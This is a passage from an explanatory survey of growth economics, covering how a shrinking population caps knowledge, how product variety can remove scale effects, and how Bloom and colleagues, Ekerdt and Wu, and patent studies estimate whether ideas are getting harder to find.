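A = A_0·[1 + (β·g_0/(λη))·(1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β).

As t grows, the exponential term goes to zero and A approaches a ceiling of A_0·(1 + β·g_0/(λη))^(1/β). When λ is one, a research force that shrinks by 1 per cent a year does only as much research over the entire future as today's force would do in 100 years at its present size. Knowledge therefore never passes the level it would reach in a century if the research force stayed constant.

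Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. With growth of 1 per cent at the start and a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year, the ceilings are:

| Assumptions | Income per person in the long run, relative to today |
|---|---|
| φ = 1, λ = 1 | 2.7 times |
| β = 2, λ = 0.75 | 1.9 times |
| β = 3, λ = 1 | 1.6 times |

Even φ = 1 does not sustain growth once the number of researchers falls towards zero. Jones reports that, with β above zero, the stock of knowledge, A, takes between 85 and 133 years to rise halfway to its ceiling. The formula gives those figures for a population shrinking by 0.5 per cent a year, and 49 to 73 years for one shrinking by 1 per cent.

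A falling population could in principle make people richer by leaving more machines per person. Jones notes that this cannot drive lasting growth if machines wear out faster than the population declines, and they typically depreciate by 3 to 5 per cent a year, well above any likely rate of population decline. The calculation also leaves out lost knowledge, which would make the outcome worse. Kremer notes that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years, though he thinks such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

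The ceiling depends on the decline continuing forever. In a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, an economy that adopts the best policies early enough can return to lasting growth. If it waits too long, even the best policy may leave the population shrinking. In discussion slides also titled *The End of Economic Growth?*, Kortum (2022) was unsure whether it matters that the few people left at the end would be only 2.7 times as rich as people today.

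### Can growth go in cycles?

In all these cases growth moves smoothly towards its long-run rate. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, proved that it may not if φ is negative enough, time moves in discrete periods and old knowledge becomes obsolete. When knowledge is above its trend, new ideas are so hard to find that too few are found to replace obsolete ones, and knowledge drops below trend. Ideas then become easy to find, and knowledge rises above trend again.

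In the main example used by Le Van and colleagues, half of all knowledge becomes obsolete each period, population grows by 10 per cent a period and λ is 0.4. Cycles appear when φ is below about −2.96, so an estimate of about −2 for the American economy is in the stable range. They describe the example as a theoretical stress test. If obsolescence is 2 per cent and everything else is unchanged, their condition puts the threshold at about −97, so cycles of this kind are very unlikely in the economy as a whole.

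## Can more products remove the scale effect instead?

In Jones's model, research subsidies cannot change long-run growth, and growth fades if the population stops growing. Several economists wanted a model that avoided both results but still explained why growth had not accelerated. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson all published such models in 1998, and Peter Howitt followed in 1999. In these second-generation models, a larger population supports more product lines. The extra researchers spread over the extra lines, so the number working on each line stays the same. Within each line φ is still one, so a constant number of researchers improves the line at a constant rate.

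### Twenty ways to guide a piston rod

In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who in the 1930s studied inventions in merchant shipping. Gilfillan noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in many different ways at about the same time. A 1901 book listed 20 mechanisms that did the same job as James Watt's piston-rod guide. A larger market might therefore produce more kinds of contraceptive, for example, instead of improving one kind faster. People gain from the wider choice, but each kind then needs its own researchers.

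In Young's model, a firm that wants to sell a product next period must first employ f·e^(μ·q) workers, where f and μ are constants and q is the product's new quality divided by the best existing quality. Raising quality by 1 per cent raises this cost by μ·q per cent. It also raises sales by a percentage that depends on how readily customers switch between products. The firm chooses the q at which the two percentages are equal. If sales rise by 3 per cent and μ is 2.5, q is 1.2, a 20 per cent improvement each period.

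Market size does not affect this choice. If the population doubles, each product could sell twice as much, but the higher profits attract new firms until each product sells only as much as before. The economy ends up with twice as many products, each still improving by 20 per cent a period.

### Adding variety to the idea production function

Jones built a general model that includes both this solution and his own. Let M be the number of product lines, and suppose it depends on population as

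M = L^η.

Each line has (1 − s)·L/M production workers and makes A·(1 − s)·L/M units. Because people value variety, income per person is

y = M^ω·A·(1 − s),

where ω measures how much they value it. With an elasticity of substitution of 4 between products, ω is one third. Doubling the number of lines then makes people 26 per cent better off, even if total output and quality stay the same. Income per person grows at the rate

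g = ω·η·n + g_A.

Jones's 1998 draft has a larger coefficient on the first term because it does not account for production workers spreading out over more product lines. This difference does not affect the cases below.

Each line also has S/M researchers, with S = s·L, so the growth of A within a line is

g_A = δ·(S/M)^λ·A^(−β) = δ·s^λ·L^(λ·(1−η))·A^(−β).

If η is one, L drops out, and if φ is also one, β is zero and A drops out too. Growth is then g_A = δ·s^λ, which does not depend on the size of the population. Population size still affects the level of income through M^ω. Doubling the population makes people 26 per cent richer, almost the same as the 25 per cent in Jones's model with r = 0.32, so we cannot use this effect to tell the two theories apart.

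Other values of η and φ give different results. For a population growing at a constant rate, growth within each line behaves as follows:

| | η below 1 | η = 1 | η above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ below 1 | steady, at r·(1 − η)·n | fades to zero | fades to zero |
| φ = 1 | keeps accelerating | steady, at δ·s^λ | fades to zero |
| φ above 1 | A becomes infinite in finite time | A becomes infinite in finite time | explodes or fades, depending on how fast growth is at the start |

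Where growth within product lines fades, income still grows at ω·η·n because new products keep arriving as the population grows. In every case with φ below one, long-run growth is proportional to population growth, as in Jones's model. Steady growth depends on the research share only in the centre cell, which requires both exponents to equal one.

If η differs slightly from one, growth changes only slowly. Suppose φ is one, growth within product lines starts at 2 per cent a year and population grows by 1 per cent a year. After a century, growth within lines is 2.2 per cent with η = 0.9 and 1.8 per cent with η = 1.1. After a thousand years, the rates are 5.4 and 0.7 per cent.

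η = 1 is easier to defend than φ = 1. If running a product line takes a fixed number of people, twice as many people can run twice as many lines. But this assumes that existing products make it neither easier nor harder to introduce new ones. Jones points out that if new lines arrive at the rate L·M^γ, the long-run value of η is 1/(1 − γ), which equals one only if γ is zero. With γ = 0.5, the number of lines grows twice as fast as the population, and growth within them dies out. Young considers a stronger spillover, in which doubling the number of products halves the cost of introducing another. The number of products then grows for ever, at a rate that rises with the size of the economy, so the strong scale effect returns.

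### What policy can change

Young complained that Jones's model removes the effect of scale "only by purging all long-run growth from the model". In the centre cell, growth continues with a constant population. It can continue even with a shrinking population if lines disappear as fast as people do, because each remaining line then has as many researchers as before. With growth of 2 per cent a year within lines, ω of one third and a population falling by 1 per cent a year, income per person would grow by about 1.7 per cent a year.

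The equation g_A = δ·s^λ also implies that policy can raise growth permanently through a subsidy that increases the research share s. This brings back a problem from Romer's model, because growth did not rise when the American research share tripled. Making the number of products proportional to population removes the effect of population size on growth but not the effect of the research share.

In Young's own model, more products can remove the scale effect, because any increase in the rewards for innovation brings in new firms and leaves research per product unchanged. For the same reason, neither opening the economy to trade nor a subsidy that refunds a fixed share of research spending affects long-run growth. To affect long-run growth, policy has to change the balance between better products and more products, for example with a subsidy that is more generous for larger improvements. Defenders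 of these models therefore face a trade-off, because the version that best explains why growth stayed flat while research expanded is also the one in which general research subsidies have no effect on long-run growth.

### Peretto's answer to the knife-edge charge

A model that needs two exponents to equal exactly one looks more fragile than a model that needs only one exponent to do so. Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, replies that steady growth holds for a "thick set" of parameter values and does not require the exponents to take these exact values.

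The argument depends on how firms enter the market. Peretto's *Cost reduction, entry, and the interdependence of market structure and economic growth* had shown that a larger number of firms divides the market and disperses research, which slows growth. If doubling firms' knowledge more than doubled what the economy can produce, growth would explode with a fixed number of firms. But rising knowledge also raises profits, which attracts entrants who take market share from existing firms. Massari and Peretto's *Super-robust endogenous growth* (2026) shows that these changes in market share can offset increasing or decreasing returns in the economy as a whole, so that each firm faces constant returns to its own research in the long run.

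Their model also predicts that, if returns to knowledge are increasing, an economy far from its long-run growth rate should return towards it more slowly than one that is close. Massari and Peretto estimate this pattern on a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution and find evidence of increasing returns. The test is indirect, since wars or the adoption of foreign technology could also make recoveries uneven.

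Growiec (2010), by contrast, argues that any model capable of exponential growth needs a knife-edge condition somewhere. If that is right, Peretto's entry mechanism removes the condition on returns to knowledge but must rely on another exact condition elsewhere. Semi-endogenous models also rely on one, because they assume that population grows exponentially. The knife-edge criticism therefore distinguishes the two schools less than it first seems to.

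### Replacing exhausted products

A more direct difficulty is that Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity falls within individual products. If φ = 1 in each line, it should stay constant there. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, reply that firms replace products that have run out of room for improvement. For example, film cameras developed from simple boxes into elaborate single-lens reflex models. Once engineers had exhausted the possibilities of film, digital cameras gave them sensors and software to improve.

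In their model, new firms invent products and established firms improve them. At some random moment a firm loses the ability to improve its product any further. Average quality then overtakes it, and eventually the firm leaves the market. Aghion and colleagues match the January 2026 version of the model to American data, with population growth of 1 per cent. A product can be improved for a little over four years on average. The formulas imply that about 40 per cent of products are still improving at any time, by 4.4 per cent a year each. Growth of 2 per cent then breaks down as follows:

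| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Improvement of existing products | 1.78 |
| New products starting below average quality | −0.11 |
| Growing number of products | 0.33 |

With a constant population, growth falls only to 1.78 per cent. A researcher who followed one product would see research productivity for that product drop to zero, even though the economy would keep growing.

It keeps growing because the model assumes that new products start at a fixed proportion of the current average quality, 87 per cent in the calibration, so when average quality doubles, the next generation starts twice as high. This is φ = 1 again, now applied to the step from one product to the next. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the model would become semi-endogenous if new products started from a fixed level instead. They support their assumption with evidence that newer American manufacturing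 plants start out more productive than earlier ones did. This shows that newcomers inherit some of the progress of others, but not that they inherit all of it. They would also inherit some if φ were 0.5.

In the model, the amount of labour needed to invent a product must also stay constant. If it kept rising, the number of products would grow more slowly than the population, and research per product would increase. This is the case in which η is below one and growth accelerates.

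The calibration does little to test either assumption, because it treats each business establishment as a product. A restaurant that closes counts as an exhausted technology, so the exit rate of 8.7 per cent a year is little evidence of how often technologies run out. The reply does show that falling research productivity within products cannot by itself refute second-generation models. To refute them, economists would have to show that research also gets harder from one product to its replacement.

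Policy again affects long-run growth by shifting the balance between inventing products and improving them. A 10 per cent subsidy for improving products raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point, while the same subsidy for inventing them lowers it by 0.43 points, because more entrants reduce the profit from improving any one product. If the government subsidises both at the same rate, long-run growth does not change. Aghion and colleagues note that their policy predictions are then essentially the same as those of semi-endogenous models. Governments may often have to subsidise both at the same rate, since large firms do both kinds of work and a tax authority cannot easily separate them.

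### Fewer products and unlimited output

If spreading researchers over more products prevents growth from accelerating, then concentrating them on fewer products should speed up growth. The economist Philip Trammell explored this idea in a 2025 paper, *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*, and summarised it in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*.

In the centre cell of the table, λ = 1, the population is constant and each line improves by 2 per cent a year. If half the lines were dropped and everyone moved to those that remain, the loss of variety would make people 21 per cent worse off at once, with ω at one third. But each remaining line would have twice as many researchers and improve by 4 per cent a year, so within 12 years people would catch up with the path on which all the lines survive. After a century they would be almost six times as well off as on that path.

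Halving the number of lines again doubles growth again, while costing only another 21 per cent. If the number of lines keeps shrinking at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the model gives these results:

| Years | Lines remaining | Growth within each line | Income per person relative to the start | The same if all lines are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 5.4% | 1.01 times | 1.22 times |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
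| 30 | 5% | 40% | 17 times | 1.8 times |
| 40 | 1.8% | 109% | about 12,000 times | 2.2 times |

The gains come sooner if the range of products shrinks faster. If there is no limit on how fast it can shrink, output can exceed any level within any period, however short. Trammell finds that almost all second-generation models have this property, including Peretto's 2018 model, which avoids the knife edge but makes the problem of excess variety worse.

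The result depends on two features that these models share: research per line determines growth within the line, and a large enough quantity of old products can make up for the absence of new ones. Innovators in the market do not take this opportunity because each needs a monopoly on a product to recover the cost of research, and so has a reason to launch a new product instead of improving someone else's.

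Real economies cannot shrink their range of products to almost nothing or retrain a pharmacologist as a chip designer overnight. These frictions rule out infinite output, but they don't explain why nobody has tried a milder version. A government, large firm or charity could have subsidised research on a limited range of products. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as multiplying income by 100.

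One possible defence is that people tire of more of the same, so no quantity of old products can make up for a lack of new ones. Trammell thinks a model could work this way but would need contrived assumptions. As people tire of existing products, each percentage increase in variety becomes more valuable, and growth speeds up unless firms are also worse at making each newer product.

### Sharply diminishing returns

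The other way to avoid the conclusion is to assume that adding researchers to a product soon helps very little. Trammell says Young's model is the only second-generation model that avoids it, because its cost of improvement is exponential. In the example with μ = 2.5, a firm that employs a thousand times as many people on a product raises the improvement factor from 1.2 to only about 4 per period, and a million times as many raises it to 6.7. Existing knowledge still has an exponent of one, but progress depends on roughly the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers.

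Even so, Young's model leaves a good deal of excess variety. Young finds that the improvement factor that is best for consumers is 1/(1 − B) times the market's, where B is the weight people give to the next period relative to the current one. If B is one half, products should improve by a factor of 2.4 per period instead of 1.2. By Young's equations, the ideal economy in this example would have only a twentieth as many products. The optimum is at least finite, but the waste would be small only if returns diminished sharply at the amount of research that firms already do.

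Aghion and colleagues also added a limit of this kind in the September 2025 version of their paper. The March 2025 version had no upper bound on how fast a product can improve, and they credit Trammell and Jones with pointing out the need for one. They set the bound above the rate that firms choose in the market, so it does not affect their other results.

The extreme form of this reading is that there is a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a given product, however many researchers they have. Trammell finds this fairly plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Automated researchers would face the same limit. Growth would still accelerate if machines also did the production, because robots could build more robots, and each generation would do so more efficiently. Suppose the stock of robots initially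 grows by 10 per cent a year and efficiency can rise by at most 2 per cent a year. The robots' growth rate then reaches 20 per cent after 35 years and 40 per cent after 70. Output grows without bound but does not become infinite in finite time, whereas it can in semi-endogenous models with enough automation. If efficiency could instead rise by 20 per cent a year, the robots' growth rate would double every three and a half years. How quickly growth accelerates therefore depends on the maximum rate of improvement, which nobody has measured.

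The Stanford working paper is more sceptical, calling severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable". It also notes that this assumption almost rules out scale effects by itself. If extra researchers can barely speed up a product's improvement, a larger population would hardly raise growth even with a fixed range of products. The growing number of products would then no longer explain why growth has not accelerated, which is what these models were meant to explain.

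### An economy that reinvents the wheel

If returns do not diminish so sharply, second-generation models imply that economies have wasted enormous opportunities for generations, because entrepreneurs keep developing slightly different versions of the same products. Automated researchers no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago could then produce extremely fast growth by coordinating on a narrow range of products, without building anything or copying themselves. On this reading, growth would depend on whether their owners let them improve one another's products, since AI systems working for rival firms would have the same reason to spread out across products as human researchers do now.

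Trammell considers this much less plausible than sharply diminishing returns, and thinks the semi-endogenous explanation accounts for most of the long decline in research productivity. He does not dismiss the rival school, partly because many growth theorists still accept it. But if concentrating research brought such large gains, human institutions could have done it all along, and it is hard to believe that none of them did.

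## What do growth and research spending imply about the exponent?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates β = 3.1 for the American economy by comparing eight decades of productivity growth with research spending. The 2017 working paper gave 3.4. The method needs little data and works for a single product as well as for a whole economy, but the estimate depends on several choices that cannot be settled from the data.

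### The economy-wide calculation

If λ is 1, research productivity equals δ·A^(−β), so it falls by β per cent whenever A rises by 1 per cent. This gives

β = −(growth rate of research productivity) / (growth rate of A).

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) use TFP to measure A in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Their figures from 1950 onwards come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those for the 1930s and 1940s come from the economist Robert Gordon. The Bureau subtracts the contribution of research and other intellectual property from TFP. Bloom, Jones and colleagues add it back because, in the model, that contribution is part of the effect of ideas.

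To measure research input S, they start with investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that covers research and development, software, and artistic works such as films. They divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, so that higher salaries alone don't count as more research. They call the result the effective number of researchers.

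| | Change from the 1930s to the early 2000s | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of researchers | up 23-fold | +4.3% |
| TFP growth | down by a factor of 1.8 | −0.8% |
| Research productivity | down 41-fold | −5.1% |
| Level of TFP | up about 3.3-fold | +1.65% |

Dividing 5.1 by 1.65 gives a β of 3.1, so each time TFP doubles, the economy needs 8.6 times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. If β were zero, growth should have risen 23-fold along with research effort, but it fell by more than 40 per cent.

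### Chips, crops and firms

TFP for a whole economy mixes thousands of technologies, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation where they could measure progress more directly. For computer chips they used the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years from the early 1970s (Moore's law). For crops they used the harvest per acre on American farms. For firms they used the accounts of publicly listed companies, with four measures of growth.

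| Case | Measure of A | Research productivity, change per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | yield per acre | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | yield per acre | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | yield per acre | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | yield per acre | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
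| Listed firms, three decades | sales | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, three decades | stock-market value | −9.2% | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, three decades | number of employees | −14.5% | 1.8 |
| Listed firms, three decades | sales per employee | −4.5% | 1.1 |

The first figure for each crop counts only research on making the plant more productive, and the second adds research on protecting it from pests and disease. For wheat, this choice alone nearly halves β. Research productivity for cotton rose on the broader definition, so the paper's own data contain an exception to the summary that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look."

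Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the smallest positive β in the table, because β measures the decline per unit of progress and not per year. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, so it doubled some twenty times over the period, and each doubling reduced research productivity by only about 13 per cent. TFP takes about 42 years to double at 1.65 per cent a year, and each doubling cuts research productivity by 88 per cent. Chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers by the end because they had made so much progress, not because each step was much harder than the last. With λ = 1, φ for chips is about 0.8, so past discoveries helped chip research a great deal.

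The results for firms are harder to interpret because a company's sales can rise when it finds better ideas, takes customers from a rival, or buys another company. Still, according to the science and technology blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund used the same method and found that firms' research productivity was also falling outside the United States, in China and Germany.

New drugs are unusual because Bloom and colleagues count the number approved each year instead of a percentage improvement. From 1970 to 2014, research effort rose ninefold, while research productivity fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007 and then partly recovered to a fifth of its initial level. If every drug counts equally and λ is 1, this implies a negative φ, since the absolute flow of discoveries per researcher fell. But the count gives a minor variation on an existing treatment the same weight as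 a breakthrough cancer drug, and Bloom and colleagues doubt that it measures the output of ideas properly.

All these cases are evidence against a constant φ of one within each product line, although a second-generation model can still hold if replacement products restore the lost opportunities. They also suggest that no single β describes all research. Jones thinks the differences between industries have been studied too little, and suggests that new ideas may be much harder to find in education and construction than in semiconductors.

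### Duplication and the balanced path

The calculation so far assumes λ = 1. A lower λ attributes part of the fall in research productivity to duplicated effort, which leaves less for β to explain. Since g_A changes at the rate λ·g_S − β·g_A, the American figures give

−0.8 = 4.3·λ − 1.65·β.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so every value of λ has a β that fits the data equally well.

| λ | β | φ | r = λ/β |
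|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |

If growth had been constant, the left side would be zero and the data would determine only the ratio λ/β. Growth actually slowed a little, so r varies down the table, but much less than φ does. The evidence therefore shows much more clearly what long-run growth a given rise in research can sustain than whether past discoveries help or hinder new ones. A φ of zero or more requires a λ of about 0.2 or less. With λ at 0.2, doubling the number of researchers would raise their output by only 15 per cent. No positive λ is compatible with φ = 1.

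Economists often estimate r by dividing the average growth of A by the average growth of research, which here gives 1.65/4.3, or 0.38. This would be correct on a balanced growth path, but the American economy was not on one, since TFP growth fell by more than 40 per cent. The longer calculation, however, attributes the whole slowdown to the difficulty of finding ideas. If growth was unusually fast in the first decades for some other reason, and would otherwise have been constant at 1.65 per cent, β with λ = 1 is 2.6 instead of 3.1.

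The method also assumes that δ is constant. Better universities, faster communication or heavier regulation could all change how much a researcher discovers at any given stock of knowledge. The method cannot distinguish a steady decline in δ from a higher β. Studies that use differences between countries, industries or regions can control for some of these influences, and those based on patents typically find much higher values of φ.

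### The units of knowledge

β also depends on how one measures A. Suppose an economist uses B = A² instead. B grows twice as fast as A in percentage terms, while the research behind it is the same, so

(dB/dt)/B = 2·δ·S^λ·A^(−β) = 2·δ·S^λ·B^(−β/2).

Squaring the measure of progress halves β and doubles r. Chip density, for example, is roughly the inverse square of the spacing between transistors. Using the same chips and research budgets, engineers who measured progress by how closely they could place transistors along a line would therefore find a β of 0.4, where Bloom and colleagues find 0.2.

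The sign of φ also depends on the units. With β = 3.1, φ is −2.1. If we square the measure of knowledge, φ becomes −0.55, and if we raise it to the fourth power, φ is about 0.2. Whether research shows "fishing out" therefore depends on how we measure knowledge. Raising the measure to a power divides β by that power, so only β = 0, or equivalently φ = 1, stays the same under every such change. We can therefore use the data to reject φ = 1 without agreeing on the right units for knowledge.

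TFP is a sensible measure of productivity for the economy as a whole, since by definition 1 per cent more TFP means 1 per cent more output from the same labour and capital. Economists also measure productivity by how much extra labour would have the same effect. If labour earns two thirds of income, 1.5 per cent more effective labour raises output by 1 per cent, so an economist who finds β = 3 using TFP would find β = 2 using the labour measure. The choice doesn't affect predicted income, because r is 1.5 times as large with the labour measure, but each 1 per cent increase in A adds only two thirds as much to output for given capital.

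No such conversion exists between a crop's yield and a chip's density. The difference between 7.2 for corn and 0.2 for chips partly reflects how much harder research became, and partly that chip density doubles routinely while crop yield takes half a century to double. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the 2017 version, questioned why proportional growth should be the benchmark. It suits living standards because steady growth in income means steady percentage growth, but the choice is more arbitrary for an individual technology.

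### Wrong inputs and wrong outputs

Critics have questioned both series because intellectual property products include films and novels, which do little for productivity elsewhere, and because the American figures leave out research done abroad. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried other measures. The number of American researchers rises almost exactly as fast as their main series. The number of researchers in all OECD countries rose 3.4-fold from 1981 to 2015, and with China and Russia included it rose 1.9-fold from 1994 to 2015. With these broader measures, research productivity falls by as much or more.

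A deeper problem is that these statistics miss much innovation entirely. Jones thinks the effort of starting a firm should arguably count as research, and Walmart, which changed retailing across the country, reports no research spending. Missing a constant share of research would not matter, because the method uses only growth rates. But if inventors in the 1930s mostly worked in sheds and machine shops, and their successors work in corporate laboratories that report their budgets, the 23-fold increase is too large.

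Growth in research would have to be overstated by an implausible amount to change the conclusion. If research had risen only tenfold, β would be 2.4 with λ = 1. β would be as low as one only if research had less than doubled since the 1930s, a period in which the American population more than doubled.

TFP growth, by contrast, may be underestimated because statisticians miss improvements in quality. If true growth averaged one percentage point more than measured growth and did not slow down, β would be 4.3/2.65, or about 1.6. Even this large correction leaves φ below zero. For β to fall to one, true growth would have to have averaged 4.3 per cent a year for more than seventy years.

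TFP also changes for reasons unrelated to ideas. It fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, and as Jones points out, these countries surely did not lose knowledge. More probably, labour and capital moved to less productive firms. In the United States, the allocation of labour may instead have improved as women and Black Americans gained access to jobs that had been closed to them. If so, β is higher than the standard calculation suggests.

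### Defensive research

Some research is meant to protect a position rather than advance technology. A firm may patent variations on its own product to keep competitors out, and plant breeders must keep finding new resistance genes because pests evolve. If such work has taken up a growing share of research budgets, output per researcher would have fallen even if good ideas were as easy to find as before.

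The defensive share of research would have to be very high to explain most of the decline. If no research was defensive in the 1930s and half of it is now, useful research has risen 11.5-fold and β is 2.5. Even if nine tenths of today's research were defensive, β would be about 1.2.

The crop data give a more direct test because they list research on crop protection separately. Adding it to the total lowers β for all four crops, because spending on protection grew more slowly than spending on better plants. A shift towards defensive research therefore cannot explain the fall in research productivity in farming. Nobody has separated out defensive research in this way for the whole economy, where legal and commercial motives for it may be stronger.

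### Are today's researchers less able?

Research has expanded much faster than the population, and the additional researchers may be less suited to the work than those who would have become researchers anyway. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017.

Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages to allow for differences in researchers' ability. Ekerdt and Wu point out that this works only with the wage of a researcher of constant ability. If 100 researchers who earn $100,000 each are joined by 100 others who are half as able and earn $50,000 each, total spending is $15 million. Dividing by $100,000 correctly gives the equivalent of 150 of the original researchers, but dividing by the new average wage of $75,000 gives 200, the headcount. Using the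 average college graduate's wage has the same flaw if graduates have become less able on average.

Nobody observes ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. A federal survey of college graduates shows who does research as their main activity and follows some of them as they change jobs. People who leave research earn less than those who stay, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average. Earnings among researchers have also become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if people of lower ability had begun to enter the profession. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model of career choice to these patterns. They conclude that people of lower ability entered research mainly because college education expanded, not because graduates shifted towards research, since the share of graduates who do research has fallen.

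In the 2026 appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu also report that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Future scientists and engineers also had lower and more varied test scores in a cohort surveyed from 1997 than in one surveyed from 1979, while other workers' scores changed little. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have had less experience, or more existing knowledge to master before they could contribute. Having more to master would be a real increase in the difficulty of research, and so part of β.

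Duplication and falling average ability affect long-run growth differently. If adding researchers increases duplication, output per researcher keeps falling as long as their number grows. But average ability falls only while research takes a rising share of the workforce. Once that share is constant, the new researchers from a growing population are as able as the existing ones. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call the decline in ability transitional and remove its effect before estimating φ. On their data, φ is −0.8 if average ability is assumed constant. Correcting for ability raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, which implies a β of about 1 and a φ of about zero.

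Most of the gap between the β estimates of 3.1 and 1 comes from the starting point rather than the correction for ability, since Ekerdt and Wu find a β of 1.8 before making that correction. Their count of researchers rises at a similar rate to the older series after 1960, so the lower starting point probably comes mainly from leaving out the decades before then, when research expanded fast and TFP growth was high. The correction itself, a halving of ability over 57 years, is a decline of 1.2 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues had already tested one of nearly the same size by letting skilled wages grow one percentage point a year faster than in the data, which lowers their β to 2.5. Dividing spending by GDP per person instead of wages gives 2.6.

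The estimate also assumes that pay is a good guide to research ability. That is doubtful in universities, where salaries often follow seniority and field, and where some of the most talented people accept lower pay in exchange for more freedom. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, because a profession that grows sixfold in two generations is very unlikely to keep the same average ability.

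A later version by Ekerdt and Wu, which extends the data to 2021, again finds that average ability has halved.

### Growth that cannot continue

The value of r also determines how much of past growth was temporary. Jones (2002) attributed about 80 per cent of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising education and research intensity. The 2022 review also includes employment and the allocation of workers, and calculates its estimates by subtraction.

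The figures for education and employment come from long-run trends. Average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade, a year of schooling raises wages by 5 to 7 per cent, and the share of the population in work rose from around 55 to 62 per cent. That leaves TFP growth of 1.3 points, of which Jones assigns 1.0 to ideas and the rest to a better allocation of talent, mostly because discrimination declined. The allocation figure is a guess informed by one study. Another study found that resource allocation within American manufacturing had worsened, though its authors thought measurement error explained at least two thirds of the change.

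To divide the last percentage point, Jones assumes that A is proportional to S^r, as it is when growth rates are constant. The contribution of ideas is then r times the growth of research input, which is the sum of labour-force growth and growth in the research share:

1.0 = r·(g_L + g_s).

If labour-force growth g_L is 1 per cent a year and r is one third, the research share must have grown by 2 per cent a year. If r is one half, the share must have grown by only 1 per cent a year, and population growth accounts for half a percentage point of income growth instead of a third. Jones acknowledges that the equation cannot determine both r and the growth rate of the research share. As an outside check, the recorded research share tripled between 1950 and 1993, growing by 2.6 per cent a year, which would put r at about 0.28. If unrecorded research grew more slowly than recorded research, r would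 be higher.

In the long run, only the term r·g_L remains. The table shows the resulting growth of A for each estimate of β, with λ = 1.

| Estimate | β | With population growth of 1% | With population growth of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, published | 3.1 | 0.32% | 0.16% |
| Bloom and colleagues, faster wage growth | 2.5 | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| Ekerdt and Wu, constant ability | 1.8 | 0.56% | 0.28% |
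| Ekerdt and Wu, falling ability | about 1 | 1.03% | 0.51% |

The last row also implies that much less of the past growth in ideas was temporary. On Ekerdt and Wu's figures, the share of the labour force in research rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, while researchers' average ability halved. These changes nearly cancel out, so most of the increase in effective research came from growth in the labour force. Growth in ideas would still slow if labour force growth did.

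The temporary sources of growth will run out at different times. Education is closest to its limit. The share of young Americans who finish high school has been around 85 per cent since the 1990s, and the share who complete a four-year degree has stayed at about a third. The share of the labour force doing research is much further from any limit. If it kept rising by 2 per cent a year from 1.4 per cent, it would take about a century to reach 10 per cent. Jones also expects China and India to supply many researchers whose talents earlier generations had no chance to use, and women remain underrepresented among inventors in most countries.

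## Why do patent studies find a much higher exponent?

Growth accounting puts φ at about −2 for the American economy when λ is one. Regression studies, most of which count patents instead of measuring productivity, typically put it a little below one. If knowledge doubles, the same researchers make about 1.7 times as many discoveries a year with φ at 0.8, but only a quarter as many with φ at −2.

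### The average estimate

In *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, a meta-analysis of existing estimates, Neves and Sequeira (2018) found an average φ below but close to one. *Meta-analytical Spillovers*, a short Research Bulletin article about the study, puts the average at around 0.8 and reports that they found no publication bias, which arises when studies with significant results are more likely to be published.

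The average combines quite different kinds of study. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that account for research done abroad, and lower in those that use regional data, include only rich economies, or measure existing knowledge by something other than past patents. In *The Production of Knowledge*, an earlier version by Neves and Sequeira (2017), the confidence interval for the average extended above one, so Romer's assumption remained possible. Estimates in that version were also lower in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. Some of these patterns are fragile. For example, studies using industry data tended to have lower estimates in the 2017 version, but higher ones according to the bulletin.

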